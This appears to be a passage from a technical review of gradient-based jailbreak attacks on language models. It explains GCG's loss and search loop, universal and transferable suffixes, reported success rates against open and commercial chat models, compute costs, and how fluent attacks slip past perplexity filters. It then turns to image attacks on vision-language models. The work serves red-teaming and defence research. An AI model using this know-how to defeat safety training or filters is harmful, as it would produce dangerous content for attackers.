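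In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) averaged the gradients over many inputs to find a short phrase that would work on all of them. One added word made a model that compares sentences label as contradictions 99.4% of the pairs in which the second sentence followed from the first. *AutoPrompt*, by Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), added a check on the gradient's estimate. It uses the gradient to shortlist words for one position, then runs the model on each and keeps the best. The method was designed to find out what language models already know. With a prompt found this way, one model classified film reviews with 91.4% accuracy, compared with 85.2% for a handwritten prompt.

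Two other methods make the text itself continuous. GBDA, from *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* by Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), replaces the text with a table of probabilities, one for each token at each position. It adjusts the table by ordinary gradient descent, using a smooth approximation to random sampling, and the attacker then draws texts from the table. GBDA produced a distribution of attacks two years before GCG. But it draws each token independently, so the table can't capture words that work only in combination.

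PEZ, a method by Wen and colleagues, keeps a continuous prompt. In each step it rounds a copy to the nearest tokens, computes the gradient at that copy, and uses it to update the unrounded original. Small updates can add up until the nearest token changes. Wen and colleagues borrowed the idea from work on neural networks with binary weights and used PEZ mainly to write prompts for image generators.

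Early attempts to use such methods against chat models mostly failed. Zou and colleagues suspect this was partly because researchers carried over a restriction from attacks on text classifiers. Those attacks kept the altered text close to the original, since a classifier that mislabels gibberish has hardly failed. Jailbreaks don't need this restriction, because a harmful answer is a failure whatever text produced it.

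### The loss that GCG minimises

GCG minimises the same loss as AutoDAN, the negative log-probability that the target begins its answer with a particular affirmative opening. Let $x_{1:n}$ be all the tokens of the input, including the request, the suffix and the chat formatting, and let $x^{\star}_{n+1:n+H}$ be the $H$ tokens of the opening. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n}) = -\log p(x^{\star}_{n+1:n+H}\mid x_{1:n})$$

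and the search may change only the suffix tokens. If the target gives the opening a probability of 1%, the loss is about 4.6. At 90%, it is about 0.1.

Zou and colleagues chose to maximise the probability of an agreeable opening rather than a complete harmful answer. They expected that a model that had begun by agreeing would usually continue, which is also why handwritten jailbreaks dictate an agreeable opening. A request has many acceptable answers, and the model may assign a low probability to the one chosen even when it would comply with the request. A complete answer also fits only one request, and they wanted one suffix to work for many.

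The opening has to restate the request. If the loss covered only a first word of agreement, the search could succeed with a suffix that makes the model ignore the request and agree to something harmless.

The loss is only a proxy for success. The target model can begin by agreeing and then give a useless answer, or it can comply in words that do not lower the loss.

### One step of the search

GCG starts from an arbitrary suffix and repeats four operations.

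1. The program computes the gradient $\nabla_{e_{x_i}}\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n})$ for every suffix position $i$. This gives one number for each token in the vocabulary.
2. For each position, it shortlists the $k$ tokens with the most negative numbers: $\mathcal{X}_i = \text{Top-}k\left(-\nabla_{e_{x_i}}\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n})\right)$. It can ignore the current token's own entry, which is the same in every comparison at that position.
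3. It creates $B$ candidate suffixes. For each one, it picks a position at random and replaces the token there with a random choice from that position's shortlist.
4. It runs the model on all $B$ candidates, calculates their exact losses, and continues from the candidate with the lowest loss.

In the original experiments, the shortlists reduced the 640,000 possible swaps to 5,120, and the program tested 512 of these in each step. The last operation is greedy because it takes the best swap tested without considering how it will affect later steps. The published algorithm compares the candidates only with one another, not with the current suffix, so the loss can rise from one step to the next.

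AutoPrompt differs from GCG mainly in the third operation. It chooses one position in advance and runs the whole batch of tests there, while GCG spreads the same number of tests over all positions. Zou and colleagues describe this change as seemingly minor but report that it had a surprisingly large effect.

### A worked example

Suppose the vocabulary has four words: lamp, river, cloud and spoon. The suffix is one word, currently "lamp", and the loss is 2.0. All numbers here are invented.

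| Word | Gradient entry | Estimated loss | Exact loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| lamp (current) | 0.3 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| river | −0.9 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| cloud | −0.5 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| spoon | 0.6 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

The estimated loss for "river" is $2.0 + (-0.9 - 0.3) = 0.8$, the lowest of the four. HotFlip's rule would choose "river" without computing its exact loss, and the loss would rise to 2.4. With a shortlist of two, GCG computes the exact loss of both "river" and "cloud" and chooses "cloud", whose loss is 1.1.

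To see how the estimate can be so wrong, imagine blending "lamp" gradually into "river", with $t$ as the share of "river". Suppose the loss along the way is $2.0 - 1.2t + 1.6t^2$. It starts to fall at the rate given by the gradient, reaches its lowest point of about 1.8 when the blend is three-eighths "river", and then climbs to 2.4 at "river" itself. The attack can't use the blend with the lowest loss because no word in the vocabulary corresponds to it.

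The program could test all four words without using the gradient, but it can't test all 640,000 swaps, and most swaps picked at random would do nothing useful. The gradient makes the search feasible by narrowing the swaps to a shortlist, and the exact evaluation corrects the gradient's mistakes among the words on that list. It doesn't catch mistakes about the other words, so if "spoon" had been the best word, GCG would have missed it in this step.

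GCG differs from AutoPrompt when the suffix has more than one word. Suppose the best swap in the second position would lower the loss to 0.7. If AutoPrompt had chosen the first position for this step, it could lower the loss only to 1.1. GCG draws candidates from both positions, so it might find the better swap.

### One suffix for many requests and several models

A suffix made for one request may fail on the next. To find a universal one, the program adds up the losses for several requests. For a suffix $p$, requests $x^{(1)},\dots,x^{(m)}$ and a set of models $S$, it minimises

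$$\sum_{s\in S}\ \sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathcal{L}^{(s)}_{j}\left(x^{(j)}\,\|\,p\right)$$

where $\|$ means that the suffix follows the request. Each request has its own affirmative opening. The program adds up the gradients to make the shortlists, and the exact losses to choose the winner. Before adding the gradients it limits their size, so that no single request dominates the sum.

Zou and colleagues found that optimising for all the requests from the start worked less well than adding them gradually. Their program starts with one request and adds the next only when the current suffix succeeds on all the earlier requests.

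Combining models is simple if they divide text into the same tokens, because their gradient entries then refer to the same vocabulary and the program can add them directly. Wallace and colleagues had already averaged the gradients of two models in 2019 and found that the resulting words fooled a third model just as badly.

### What the 2023 experiments found

Zou and colleagues created AdvBench for their tests. It contains harmful strings, which the attack must make the model output word for word, and harmful behaviours, for which any reasonable attempt by the model to comply counts as a success. They ran GCG and the three older optimisers for the same number of steps, and gave GCG and AutoPrompt the same number of candidates per step.

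| Target | Test | GCG | AutoPrompt | PEZ | GBDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | Exact string, one at a time | 88% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Vicuna 7B | Behaviour, a new suffix for each | 99% | 95% | 11% | 4% |
| Vicuna 7B | 100 new behaviours, one shared suffix | 98% | 98% | 3% | 6% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Exact string, one at a time | 57% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Behaviour, a new suffix for each | 56% | 45% | 0% | 0% |
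| Llama 2 7B Chat | 100 new behaviours, one shared suffix | 84% | 35% | 1% | 0% |

The paper's best-known figures, 99 of 100 behaviours and 88 of 100 exact strings, both come from Vicuna. AutoPrompt did almost as well as GCG on the behaviours, so that result is little evidence of GCG's advantage on Vicuna. GCG was far ahead on the strings, which are a stricter test of the optimiser because the model has to produce one particular text. On Llama 2, which had much heavier safety training, GCG also led clearly on the behaviours when a single suffix had to work for all of them.

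Surprisingly, on Llama 2 the shared suffix, optimised on 25 behaviours, succeeded on 84% of new ones, while suffixes optimised for a single behaviour succeeded on only 56%. One possible reason is that the shared search scores each candidate on up to 25 requests, so it uses far more computation for the same number of steps. Averaging over requests may also keep it from overfitting to any single one. The paper does not test either explanation.

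Some of the suffixes were partly readable. One contained what amounted to an instruction about how to begin the reply, so the search had produced a trick that people already used in handwritten jailbreaks. Others had no obvious meaning.

Zou and colleagues then tried their suffixes on commercial models whose weights they did not have. The success rates below are for 388 behaviours.

| What they sent | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude Instant 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
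|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Request plus an instruction to open agreeably | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Suffix made on two Vicuna models (better of two) | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0% | 31.7% |
| Suffix made on Vicuna and Guanaco models | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Three suffixes joined together | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
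| Success with any of these four suffixes | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The paper's introduction reports these results as up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66% on PaLM 2 and 2.1% on Claude. The 84% does not match any of the detailed results, and another passage gives 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4. Whichever version is right, GPT-4 was much harder to attack than a single figure for both models would imply.

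The other two figures come from the last row, where the attacker gets four attempts at each behaviour. No single suffix exceeded 36.1% on PaLM 2. PaLM 2 also got more attempts than the other models, because Zou and colleagues drew eight answers to each prompt and counted a success if any was harmful. Its 66% therefore allows up to 32 answers per behaviour, compared with four for GPT-4. Plain requests still scored zero on PaLM 2, so the suffixes clearly had an effect, but the table can't show whether PaLM 2 was weaker than GPT-4.

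GPT-3.5 still refused some requests. One of the researchers reworded these by hand, spending at most 30 seconds on each, and nearly all of them then succeeded. The paper doesn't report how the reworded requests would have done without a suffix.

### What later versions change

Most GCG variants published since then keep the basic loop and change one part of it. Some change the loss. According to the review of earlier work in *Breadth Beats Depth* (Xiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026), DSN adds a term that makes refusals less likely, and GJO relaxes the requirement that the answer follow a fixed pattern. REINFORCE-GCG rewards answers that a judge model classifies as harmful, which brings the loss closer to the attacker's actual goal.

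Other variants change how the program picks or applies replacements. MAC smooths the gradient over successive steps, so one misleading gradient has less effect. I-GCG can replace several tokens in one step, and it starts its search on hard requests from suffixes that worked on easier ones.

The optimised tokens can also go before the request. In *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) ran GCG on 100 AdvBench requests, placing the tokens either before or after the request, and used GPT-4 to judge the answers.

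| Target | Tokens before the request | Tokens after the request |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 10% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60% | 45% |
| Mistral 7B | 71% | 94% |
| Llama 2 7B | 35% | 40% |
| Vicuna 7B | 83% | 91% |

Neither position is better in general, since the two largest gaps, on Qwen and Mistral, are in opposite directions. Eddoubi and colleagues also measure success when the attacker may try the same tokens in both positions. For tokens optimised as a prefix, this raises the rate on Vicuna from 83% to 99%. But it also gives the attacker a second attempt, and they don't report what a second attempt in the original position would have achieved. The last column is also a recent measurement of ordinary GCG. Even with full access to the weights, its success rate ranged from 11% to 94% on models of similar size.

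A single long run has to continue from wherever its early greedy choices led. Xiao and colleagues' method, BOSS, instead makes several short runs, continues the most promising ones and picks the final suffix from all the results, without using more steps in total. When judging which runs are promising, BOSS gives extra weight to the requests with the highest loss. An average loss would keep rewarding improvements on requests where the suffix already works, because their loss never quite reaches zero.

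Each attack optimised one shared suffix on Llama 2 7B Chat and was tested on HarmBench's 200 standard behaviours. BOSS raised GCG's success rate from 43.7% to 78.7%, and I-GCG's from 29.8% to 66.8%. Despite the paper's title, breadth does not explain the whole gain. When BOSS chose the final GCG suffix by average loss alone and used the new criteria only to decide which runs to continue, the rate was 55.0%. Without BOSS, I-GCG did worse than GCG on the model it was optimised for, although it was meant to be an improvement.

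Such reversals are hard to interpret when every paper uses its own requests, judge and amount of compute. *Claudini* (2026) compares 33 optimisers, each given the same amount of compute, on the neutral task of finding a short text that makes a model output ten randomly chosen tokens. The comparison leaves out most components designed specifically for jailbreaks, such as terms that discourage refusal. It therefore measures how well each method optimises, not how dangerous it is. The figures are average losses over five models, where lower is better. "Tuned" means that an automatic search first adjusted the method's settings.

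| Optimiser | Standard settings | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Best published variant without tuning | 3.23 | 2.97 |
| MAC | 3.85 | 2.74 |
| GCG | 4.43 | 3.26 |
| AutoPrompt | 9.24 | not reported |
| GBDA | 11.01 | not reported |
| PEZ | 11.21 | not reported |

The three older methods still trail GCG by a wide margin on a task unrelated to harmful content, which supports the 2023 ranking. Only seven of the later variants beat GCG with standard settings. Tuning alone brings GCG level with the best of them, so a new attack that beats untuned GCG may be ahead because of better settings, not a better algorithm. Some of the new ideas help, since tuned MAC clearly beats tuned GCG.

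The best optimisers in *Claudini* came from an AI agent, Claude Opus 4.6, which repeatedly wrote, tested and revised new algorithms. Two of its designs tied for the lowest average loss, 1.85. The agent mostly recombined and tuned published methods, and it did much worse when it started with only GCG instead of the full collection of methods. The two winning designs did not lead on every model. On Llama 2 7B, their losses were 4.17 and 4.49, no better than untuned GCG at 4.15 and much higher than tuned GCG at 3.05.

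## Why do optimised suffixes often fail outside the model they were made on?

GCG searches for a suffix that makes one model likely to begin its answer with a set phrase. But an attacker wants a harmful answer, often from a model whose weights are secret, at an affordable cost and using text that a filter will let through. GCG doesn't optimise directly for any of these, so a suffix can reach a very low loss and still be useless in practice.

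### An agreeable opening is not a harmful answer

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) used GCG as one of eight jailbreaks in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, a study of where models store the ability to write harmful answers. For each of three models, they optimised one shared suffix on 25 harmful requests, then tested it on other requests from the same set. They graded the answers with StrongREJECT, a classifier that scores them from 0 to 1. An answer scores high only if the model complies and gives specific, relevant help.

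On Llama-3.1-8B, the average score was 0.286 on the 25 requests used in the search and 0.281 on the others. On Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B, it was 0.049 and 0.026 on the 25 requests and similar on the rest, so poor generalisation to new requests can't explain the low scores. The suffixes did make the Qwen models comply, but the responses were about unrelated subjects such as Marvel characters and fitness tips. Zou and colleagues hoped to avoid this failure by making the opening of the response restate the request.

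A refusal-phrase rule would count most such answers as successes. In *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026) ran GCG for 200 steps on Llama 2 7B Chat. With the suffix, 76% of the answers contained no refusal phrase, compared with 39% for the plain requests. Llama Guard and the HarmBench classifier found no harmful answers in either case. The suffix had changed the wording of the replies without producing harmful content. A longer run might have succeeded, but the phrase rule alone would not have shown that this one failed.

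A model can also begin by agreeing and then refuse, as Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025, *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*) found in a group of failed GCG attacks.

The same study partly answers this criticism. Ben-Tov and colleagues started the model's answer with an agreeable opening themselves and compared GCG suffixes with meaningless ones. The attack succeeded more often with the GCG suffixes, even though the opening was already there. The search therefore sometimes finds text that does more than produce the opening its loss rewards, though the loss doesn't guarantee this.

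In *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025) give further evidence that the loss is a poor guide. They made one GCG suffix for each of 50 AdvBench requests. When they tested each suffix on its own request, 34% succeeded on Llama 2 and 2% on Llama 3. When they tried every suffix on all 50 requests, the best one succeeded on 88% of the requests on Llama 2 and 18% on Llama 3.

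These two higher figures are inflated because Huang and colleagues chose the best suffix using the same requests they report results on. But they also found that an average suffix did better across all the requests than suffixes did on the requests they were made for. If the search came close to minimising a good loss, a suffix made for a particular request should be hard to beat on that request. Huang and colleagues suggest that the search stops far from the best solution, that its result depends heavily on the random seed, and that some requests produce stronger suffixes than others. This may also explain why Zou and colleagues' shared suffix did better on Llama 2 than their individual ones.

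REINFORCE-GCG's judge-based loss is one remedy, but the search can then learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

### Transfer to other models is unreliable

Besides their results on commercial services, Zou and colleagues reported that suffixes made on two Vicuna models worked on the open models Pythia, Falcon and Guanaco. They called this the first demonstration that automatically generated, universal jailbreaks transfer reliably. Many readers took it to mean that a suffix made on any open model would probably work on most others.

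Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested this on 13 open models. They optimised three suffixes on each of the three sets of source models that had worked best in 2023. Then they measured how much each suffix raised the share of harmful answers compared with the plain request, counting any decrease as zero.

Some suffixes transferred to MPT-7B and Guanaco-7B, but on Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B and one version of Starling 7B, the average increase was zero. These three models had been trained to refuse through preference optimisation, a group of methods that includes reinforcement learning from human feedback. Vicuna and many of the other open models had been fine-tuned only on examples of good answers, often written by a larger model.

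Making the suffixes on the better-defended models did not help them transfer. Suffixes made on Llama 2 7B failed on Llama 2 13B, and vice versa. They often failed even on the model they were made on. Three suffixes optimised on Llama 2 13B raised its rate of harmful answers by an average of only four percentage points. Of three suffixes optimised on both Llama 2 models together, two produced no harmful answers from either model.

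Meade and colleagues scored the answers with Llama Guard, while Zou and colleagues had used a refusal-phrase rule, so some of the disagreement comes from using different judges. Meade and colleagues also cut answers off after 64 tokens, which leaves little room for harmful detail and may have lowered the success rates they measured. They still reproduced part of the 2023 work, including the transfer to GPT-3.5, but saw little transfer to GPT-4.

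The 2023 results looked general partly because the source models and most of the open targets belonged to the more vulnerable group. Plain requests don't reveal this vulnerability. One model trained with a few hundred safety examples gave harmful answers to only 2.1% of plain requests, averaged over five test sets, yet GCG broke models of this type easily. This is a good reason to use GCG on a model whose weights the tester has, even if the suffixes fail on other models.

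Meade and colleagues argue only that most runs of GCG fail to find a transferable suffix, not that none exist. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) describes the same difficulty. Out of 100 suffixes, each optimised for a different request, it found one in particular that worked well across many requests, and it limited its analysis to that suffix and a single small model.

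### Why some suffixes work more widely than others

That study's main finding gave later researchers a way to compare suffixes. A model processes text as long lists of numbers, called activations. Averaging the activations for harmful requests and subtracting the average for harmless ones gives a "refusal direction":

$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i^{\text{harmful}} - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j^{\text{harmless}}$$

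Adding $v$ to the activations makes a model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it reduces refusals of harmful ones. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, used this direction to measure how far a suffix moves a request away from refusal. They call the quantity the suffix push:

$$\Delta = \langle a^{\text{request}}, v\rangle - \langle a^{\text{request + suffix}}, v\rangle$$

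The angle brackets denote the dot product, which here measures how strongly the activations point towards refusal. Ball and colleagues made 100 GCG suffixes for each of 100 requests on four models and tried every suffix on the other 99 requests, giving 990,000 suffix-request pairs per model. An increase of one standard deviation in the push was associated with about 3.6 times higher odds of success on Llama 3.2 1B and about 35 times higher odds on Llama 2 7B. Similarity in meaning between two requests predicted very little.

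In a joint analysis, the push was the best predictor on three of the models. On Vicuna 13B, how strongly the request itself activated the refusal direction mattered more, and requests that activated it strongly were harder to jailbreak with any suffix.

These are correlations, so Ball and colleagues also rewarded the push directly during the search. On Llama 3.2, the success rate rose from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best of six settings and fell below 1.4% at the two strongest. The increase is in the predicted direction but small, and GCG suffixes rarely work on this model even at the best setting.

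Ben-Tov and colleagues looked for the cause in attention, which carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. Chat services insert a few formatting tokens between the user's text and the answer. When they blocked attention from the suffix to these tokens, almost every successful attack on Gemma 2 2B failed. When they copied the attention outputs at these tokens from successful attacks into failed ones, most of the failed attacks succeeded.

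They then calculated how much each part of the prompt contributed at the last formatting token. GCG suffixes contributed more than 1.5 times as much as other added text, including handwritten jailbreak instructions, and the harmful request contributed very little. Suffixes that contributed more also tended to work on more requests. Most of the 1,200 suffixes worked on at least 2% of requests, and the best worked on 20% to 60%.

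The two explanations fit together. If most of the information the model carries into its answer comes from the suffix, less of it reflects the request's harmfulness, and the activations move away from refusal. The finding also suggests a defence, since weakening the suffix's dominance inside the model at least halved the attack's success with little effect on the model's other abilities.

Both studies explain transfer between requests better than transfer between models. Ben-Tov and colleagues studied each model separately. Ball and colleagues tested transfer in both directions between one pair of models, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 3B. Suffixes made on Llama 3.2 worked on Qwen more often than the reverse, and the push again predicted which ones would succeed. Too few suffixes made on Qwen worked on Llama 3.2 to analyse. Outsiders also can't measure the push on a commercial model, because its activations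 are not public.

Attacks can still transfer well to commercial models. Huang and colleagues' attack, IRIS, had a success rate of 76% on GPT-4o and 90% on GPT-3.5 when they combined it with AutoDAN. Combining it with GCG raised GCG's success rate on GPT-4o from 2% to 22%. They selected the best of 50 suffixes, so a suffix picked at random would usually do worse.

This selection largely explains why the results differ from those of Meade and colleagues. Huang and colleagues estimate that fewer than 10% of suffixes made for a single request on a single model are universal and transferable. If exactly 10% were, someone who made only three suffixes would find none that were 73% of the time. When Huang and colleagues chose the best of 50 ordinary GCG suffixes, transfer rose to between 82% and 94% against the weaker models, Mistral and Vicuna, but stayed low against the stronger ones, Llama 2 and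 Llama 3.

### What a suffix costs to make

An attack success rate based on a fixed number of steps doesn't account for how much computation each step takes. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) counts floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. Running a model with $N$ parameters on $L$ tokens takes about $2NL$ FLOPs. The paper compares GCG with PAIR and with a template attack that, at each step, tries a random choice from a small set of handwritten templates and encodings.

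For a target with $N_M$ parameters and a judge with $N_J$, the costs of one template step and one GCG step are

$$c_{\text{template}} = 2N_M L_{\text{gen}} + 2N_J L_J$$

$$c_{\text{GCG}} = 131 \cdot 2N_M L_{\text{opt}} + 2N_M L_{\text{gen}} + 2N_J L_J$$

Here $L_{\text{gen}}$ is the length of the target's answer, $L_J$ is the length of the judge's input, and $L_{\text{opt}}$ is the length of the request with its suffix. GCG tests 128 candidate suffixes in each step, and the gradient takes about as much compute as testing three more.

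The paper gives typical lengths of 180 to 320 tokens for the answer, 1,800 to 2,200 for the judge and 80 to 120 for the request with its suffix. Taking the middle of each range, a target with 7 billion parameters and a judge with 8 billion gives these costs in TFLOPs (trillions of operations):

| Part of the step | Template | GCG |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for a better suffix | 0 | 183.4 |
| Generating the target's answer | 3.5 | 3.5 |
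| Judging the answer | 32.0 | 32.0 |
| Total | 35.5 | 218.9 |

A GCG step takes about 53 times as much compute as a template step when only the target model is counted, which is the relevant comparison for an attacker who reads the answers personally. For a researcher who has to score every step automatically, the judge counts too, and the ratio falls to about 6 because judging is by far the largest part of a template step's compute.

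Ehghaghi and colleagues ran each attack for up to ten steps on HarmBench's 200 standard behaviours, with ten random seeds. They report the average compute at which half of the behaviours had succeeded, and the success rate after ten steps. These are the results for three sizes of Qwen2.5:

| Model size | GCG: compute to 50% | Templates: compute to 50% | GCG: success rate | Templates: success rate |
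|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20.0 TFLOPs | 8.2 TFLOPs | 99% | 99% |
| 3 billion | 173.7 TFLOPs | 13.4 TFLOPs | 81% | 98% |
| 7 billion | 399.7 TFLOPs | 22.8 TFLOPs | 73% | 94% |

The compute GCG needed rose 20-fold from the smallest model to the largest, while the templates needed only 2.8 times as much. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that size gives strong protection against compute-intensive gradient attacks but little against templates that need less compute.

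The success rates support this better than the compute figures do. The largest model has about 14 times as many parameters as the smallest, so each pass through it takes about 14 times as much compute, even if it is no harder to jailbreak. Most of the 20-fold increase in compute therefore comes from running a larger model. The templates' compute rises less partly because the judge uses the same amount whatever the target. GCG's success rate falls from 99% to 73%, compared with 99% to 94% for the templates, and these rates don't depend on how compute is counted.

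Some of the compute totals are also lower than the paper's own formulas imply. At the typical lengths, one call to the judge takes about 32 TFLOPs, but the templates' totals for all computation are only 8.2 to 22.8 TFLOPs. GCG's total on the smallest model, 20.0 TFLOPs, is also less than a single judge call. One possible reason is that the stated judge lengths are too high. The judge reads at most 2,500 characters of request and answer, which is roughly 600 tokens, plus its instructions. With 600 tokens in the formulas, a GCG step on the 7-billion-parameter model would use about 15 times as much compute as a template step. The reported running times on one graphics processor are 3 to 10 hours for a GCG run and half an hour to an hour for templates or PAIR, which is consistent with either figure.

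The ten-step limit is a more serious problem for the comparison. GCG changes one token per step, so after ten steps at least half of the 20-token suffix is still the arbitrary text it started from. Other studies run GCG for hundreds of steps. With more steps, the success rates reported here would probably rise, as would the compute needed. The results also don't include a success rate for the plain request over ten tries, so some of the successes may have happened without the attack.

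The judge adds another uncertainty because it compares the answer with the attacker's latest prompt, not the original request. In the paper's example of a successful PAIR attack, the prompt had changed to an innocuous task and the answer was harmless.

Other results show that extra training does not reliably make these attacks harder. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, after successive stages of training. After training on example answers, GCG succeeded on 31% of behaviours and templates on 50%. The rates rose to 52% and 67% after preference optimisation, and to 54% and 90% after a final stage of reinforcement learning. Meade and colleagues had found the preference-optimised models more robust. Both findings can be true if robustness depends on how much safety material the training contains and not on the type of training. Ehghaghi and colleagues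 suspect that Tulu's preference data included few adversarial requests.

Safety training helped against some attacks but not others. In a comparison of Qwen3-4B with a version that had gone through additional reinforcement learning for safety, PAIR's success rate fell from 98% to 75% and the templates' rate fell from 86% to 83%, but GCG's rate rose from 36% to 67%. The safety training had used adversarial prompts in natural language, so it may not have covered the unusual strings that GCG produces. Mazeika and colleagues had seen the reverse, when training against GCG gave little protection against PAIR. The safety-trained model was also harder to attack on some subjects than others, with the compute that templates needed varying about fivefold between categories of harm.

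An attacker can reduce the compute GCG needs by optimising a suffix on a small model and transferring it to the target. When Ehghaghi and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-8B, transferred suffixes succeeded on 15% of the behaviours in HarmBench and 6% of those in JailbreakBench, another test set. The success rate rose during the first few steps and then levelled off. Ehghaghi and colleagues name two different source models, Tulu 3 8B in the description of the experiment and Qwen2.5-0.5B in the results. The compute saved depends on which is right, because Tulu 3 8B is as large as the target and Qwen2.5-0.5B is 16 times smaller.

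Another way to reduce computing time is to use a faster algorithm. Cakar and colleagues report a GCG variant that takes about 2.5 minutes, compared with 81 for GCG on the same hardware, a 33-fold speed-up. It also had a higher success rate on Llama 2 7B. However, they measured success only by checking for refusal phrases, a method that had greatly overestimated ordinary GCG's success rate on the same model, so the speed-up may not apply to producing harmful answers.

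### Larger and newer models

Several studies have found that GCG does worse on larger models, though each study has a different weakness. Tan and colleagues found this in three models with 0.5 to 20 billion parameters, but each model came from a different developer, so they differed in safety training as well as size. The type of request also mattered. On the largest model, GCG succeeded on 12.3% of harmful coding requests, about three times its rate on AdvBench. Tan and colleagues suggest that harmful intent is harder for a model to recognise in a programming task.

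Cakar and colleagues kept to a single family, Gemma 3, and used their faster variant:

| Model | Answers without a refusal phrase |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 100% |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 57.7% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 33.6% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 0% |

The 100% figure is misleading because the smallest model produced incoherent text after the attack. The decline among the other three models is clear, but limited computing power restricted the search, and a larger model may need a longer search.

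*Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (Turbal, Metevier and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3 70B, the largest model in the three studies. With an hour of computing time per attack, GCG succeeded on two of 48 requests (4.17%), and the plain requests succeeded at the same rate.

This figure probably understates what GCG can do. To save memory, Turbal and colleagues stored all their target models at reduced numerical precision. On Llama 3 8B, GCG succeeded on none of the requests at reduced precision and on 25% at the usual precision. They suspect the rounding makes the gradients less reliable. These results don't show how much of the failure on the 70-billion-parameter model comes from its size, its safety training, the rounding or the time limit.

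### Garbled text is easy to detect

GCG picks tokens by their effect on the loss, and most of the tokens that lower it make no sense next to each other. A filter can detect this by measuring perplexity, which expresses how surprising a text is to a language model:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(t_1,\dots,t_L)=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log p(t_i\mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\right)$$

If the model gives every token a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10. Suppose a request of 20 tokens has this perplexity, and an attacker adds 20 tokens to which the model gives a probability of one in 10,000 each. The perplexity of the whole text rises to about 316. A perplexity filter rejects any input whose perplexity is above a chosen threshold, without needing a list of known attacks.

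Turbal and colleagues set the filter's threshold so that 90% of ordinary messages to chat services would pass. The filter reduced GCG's success rate from 68.75% to zero on Qwen2.5 7B and from 77.08% to zero on Mistral 7B.

However, the threshold was set to reject about one ordinary message in ten, which few commercial services could accept. It even blocked some requests with no suffix, lowering their success rate on Mistral from 52.08% to 47.92%. A more practical threshold would let more unusual text through, and the results don't show how much of GCG's output would pass.

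Fluent attacks are the main way around a perplexity filter. The filter measures how natural the text is, not what it means, so an attack written in ordinary language passes like any other message. On Qwen2.5 7B, AutoDAN's success rate was 91.67% with or without the filter, and Turbal and colleagues' fluent attack stayed at 97.92%.

A fluent attack that rewrites the request can make it milder, so that the model complies with something the attacker did not want. Turbal and colleagues call this loss a "jailbreak tax". GCG avoids it by leaving the request unchanged, but a filter that classifies prompts by meaning can then detect the harmful request without measuring perplexity.

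Filters matter less to developers who test their own models. They can switch the filters off, and they already have the weights, so they don't need the suffix to be readable or to work on another model. Garbled suffixes also let them test inputs that a human tester would be unlikely to write.

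## What happens when gradients are applied to images?

GCG has to shortlist token swaps and then test candidates exactly because text is made of separate tokens. Pixel values are nearly continuous, so an attacker can use gradients to adjust an image directly. Anyone with the weights of a VLM can usually find an image that makes the model comply with harmful requests. Researchers disagree about how often the same image works on a model whose weights the attacker doesn't have.

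### Why pixels are easier to optimise than tokens

An image stores three colour values for each pixel, usually whole numbers from 0 to 255. The attacker can allow fractional values during the search and round them at the end, which changes each value by at most half a level. Rounding an embedding to the nearest token can change it far more. The encoder, connector and language model also form one differentiable calculation, so the attacker can compute how every pixel affects the probability of an answer and adjust them all at once with ordinary gradient descent.

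Images also give an attack far more possible inputs to search. The open VLM MiniGPT-4 turns an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 32 visual tokens. In *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023) calculate that there are about $10^{362{,}507}$ possible images of this size, compared with $10^{128}$ possible texts of 32 words from a vocabulary of 10,000.

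Most attacks use GCG's loss with pixels in place of the suffix. For $N$ pairs of a harmful request $q_n$ and a desired response $r_n$, and a set of models $S$, the program looks for the image $x$ that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\sum_{M\in S}\ \sum_{n=1}^{N}\log p_M(r_n \mid q_n, x)$$

The target response can be a complete harmful answer or only an opening that agrees to the request. Because the image is optimized over many requests, it usually works on new ones too.

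Some attackers also want the image to look normal. They start from an ordinary image $x_0$ and require

$$\lVert x - x_0\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

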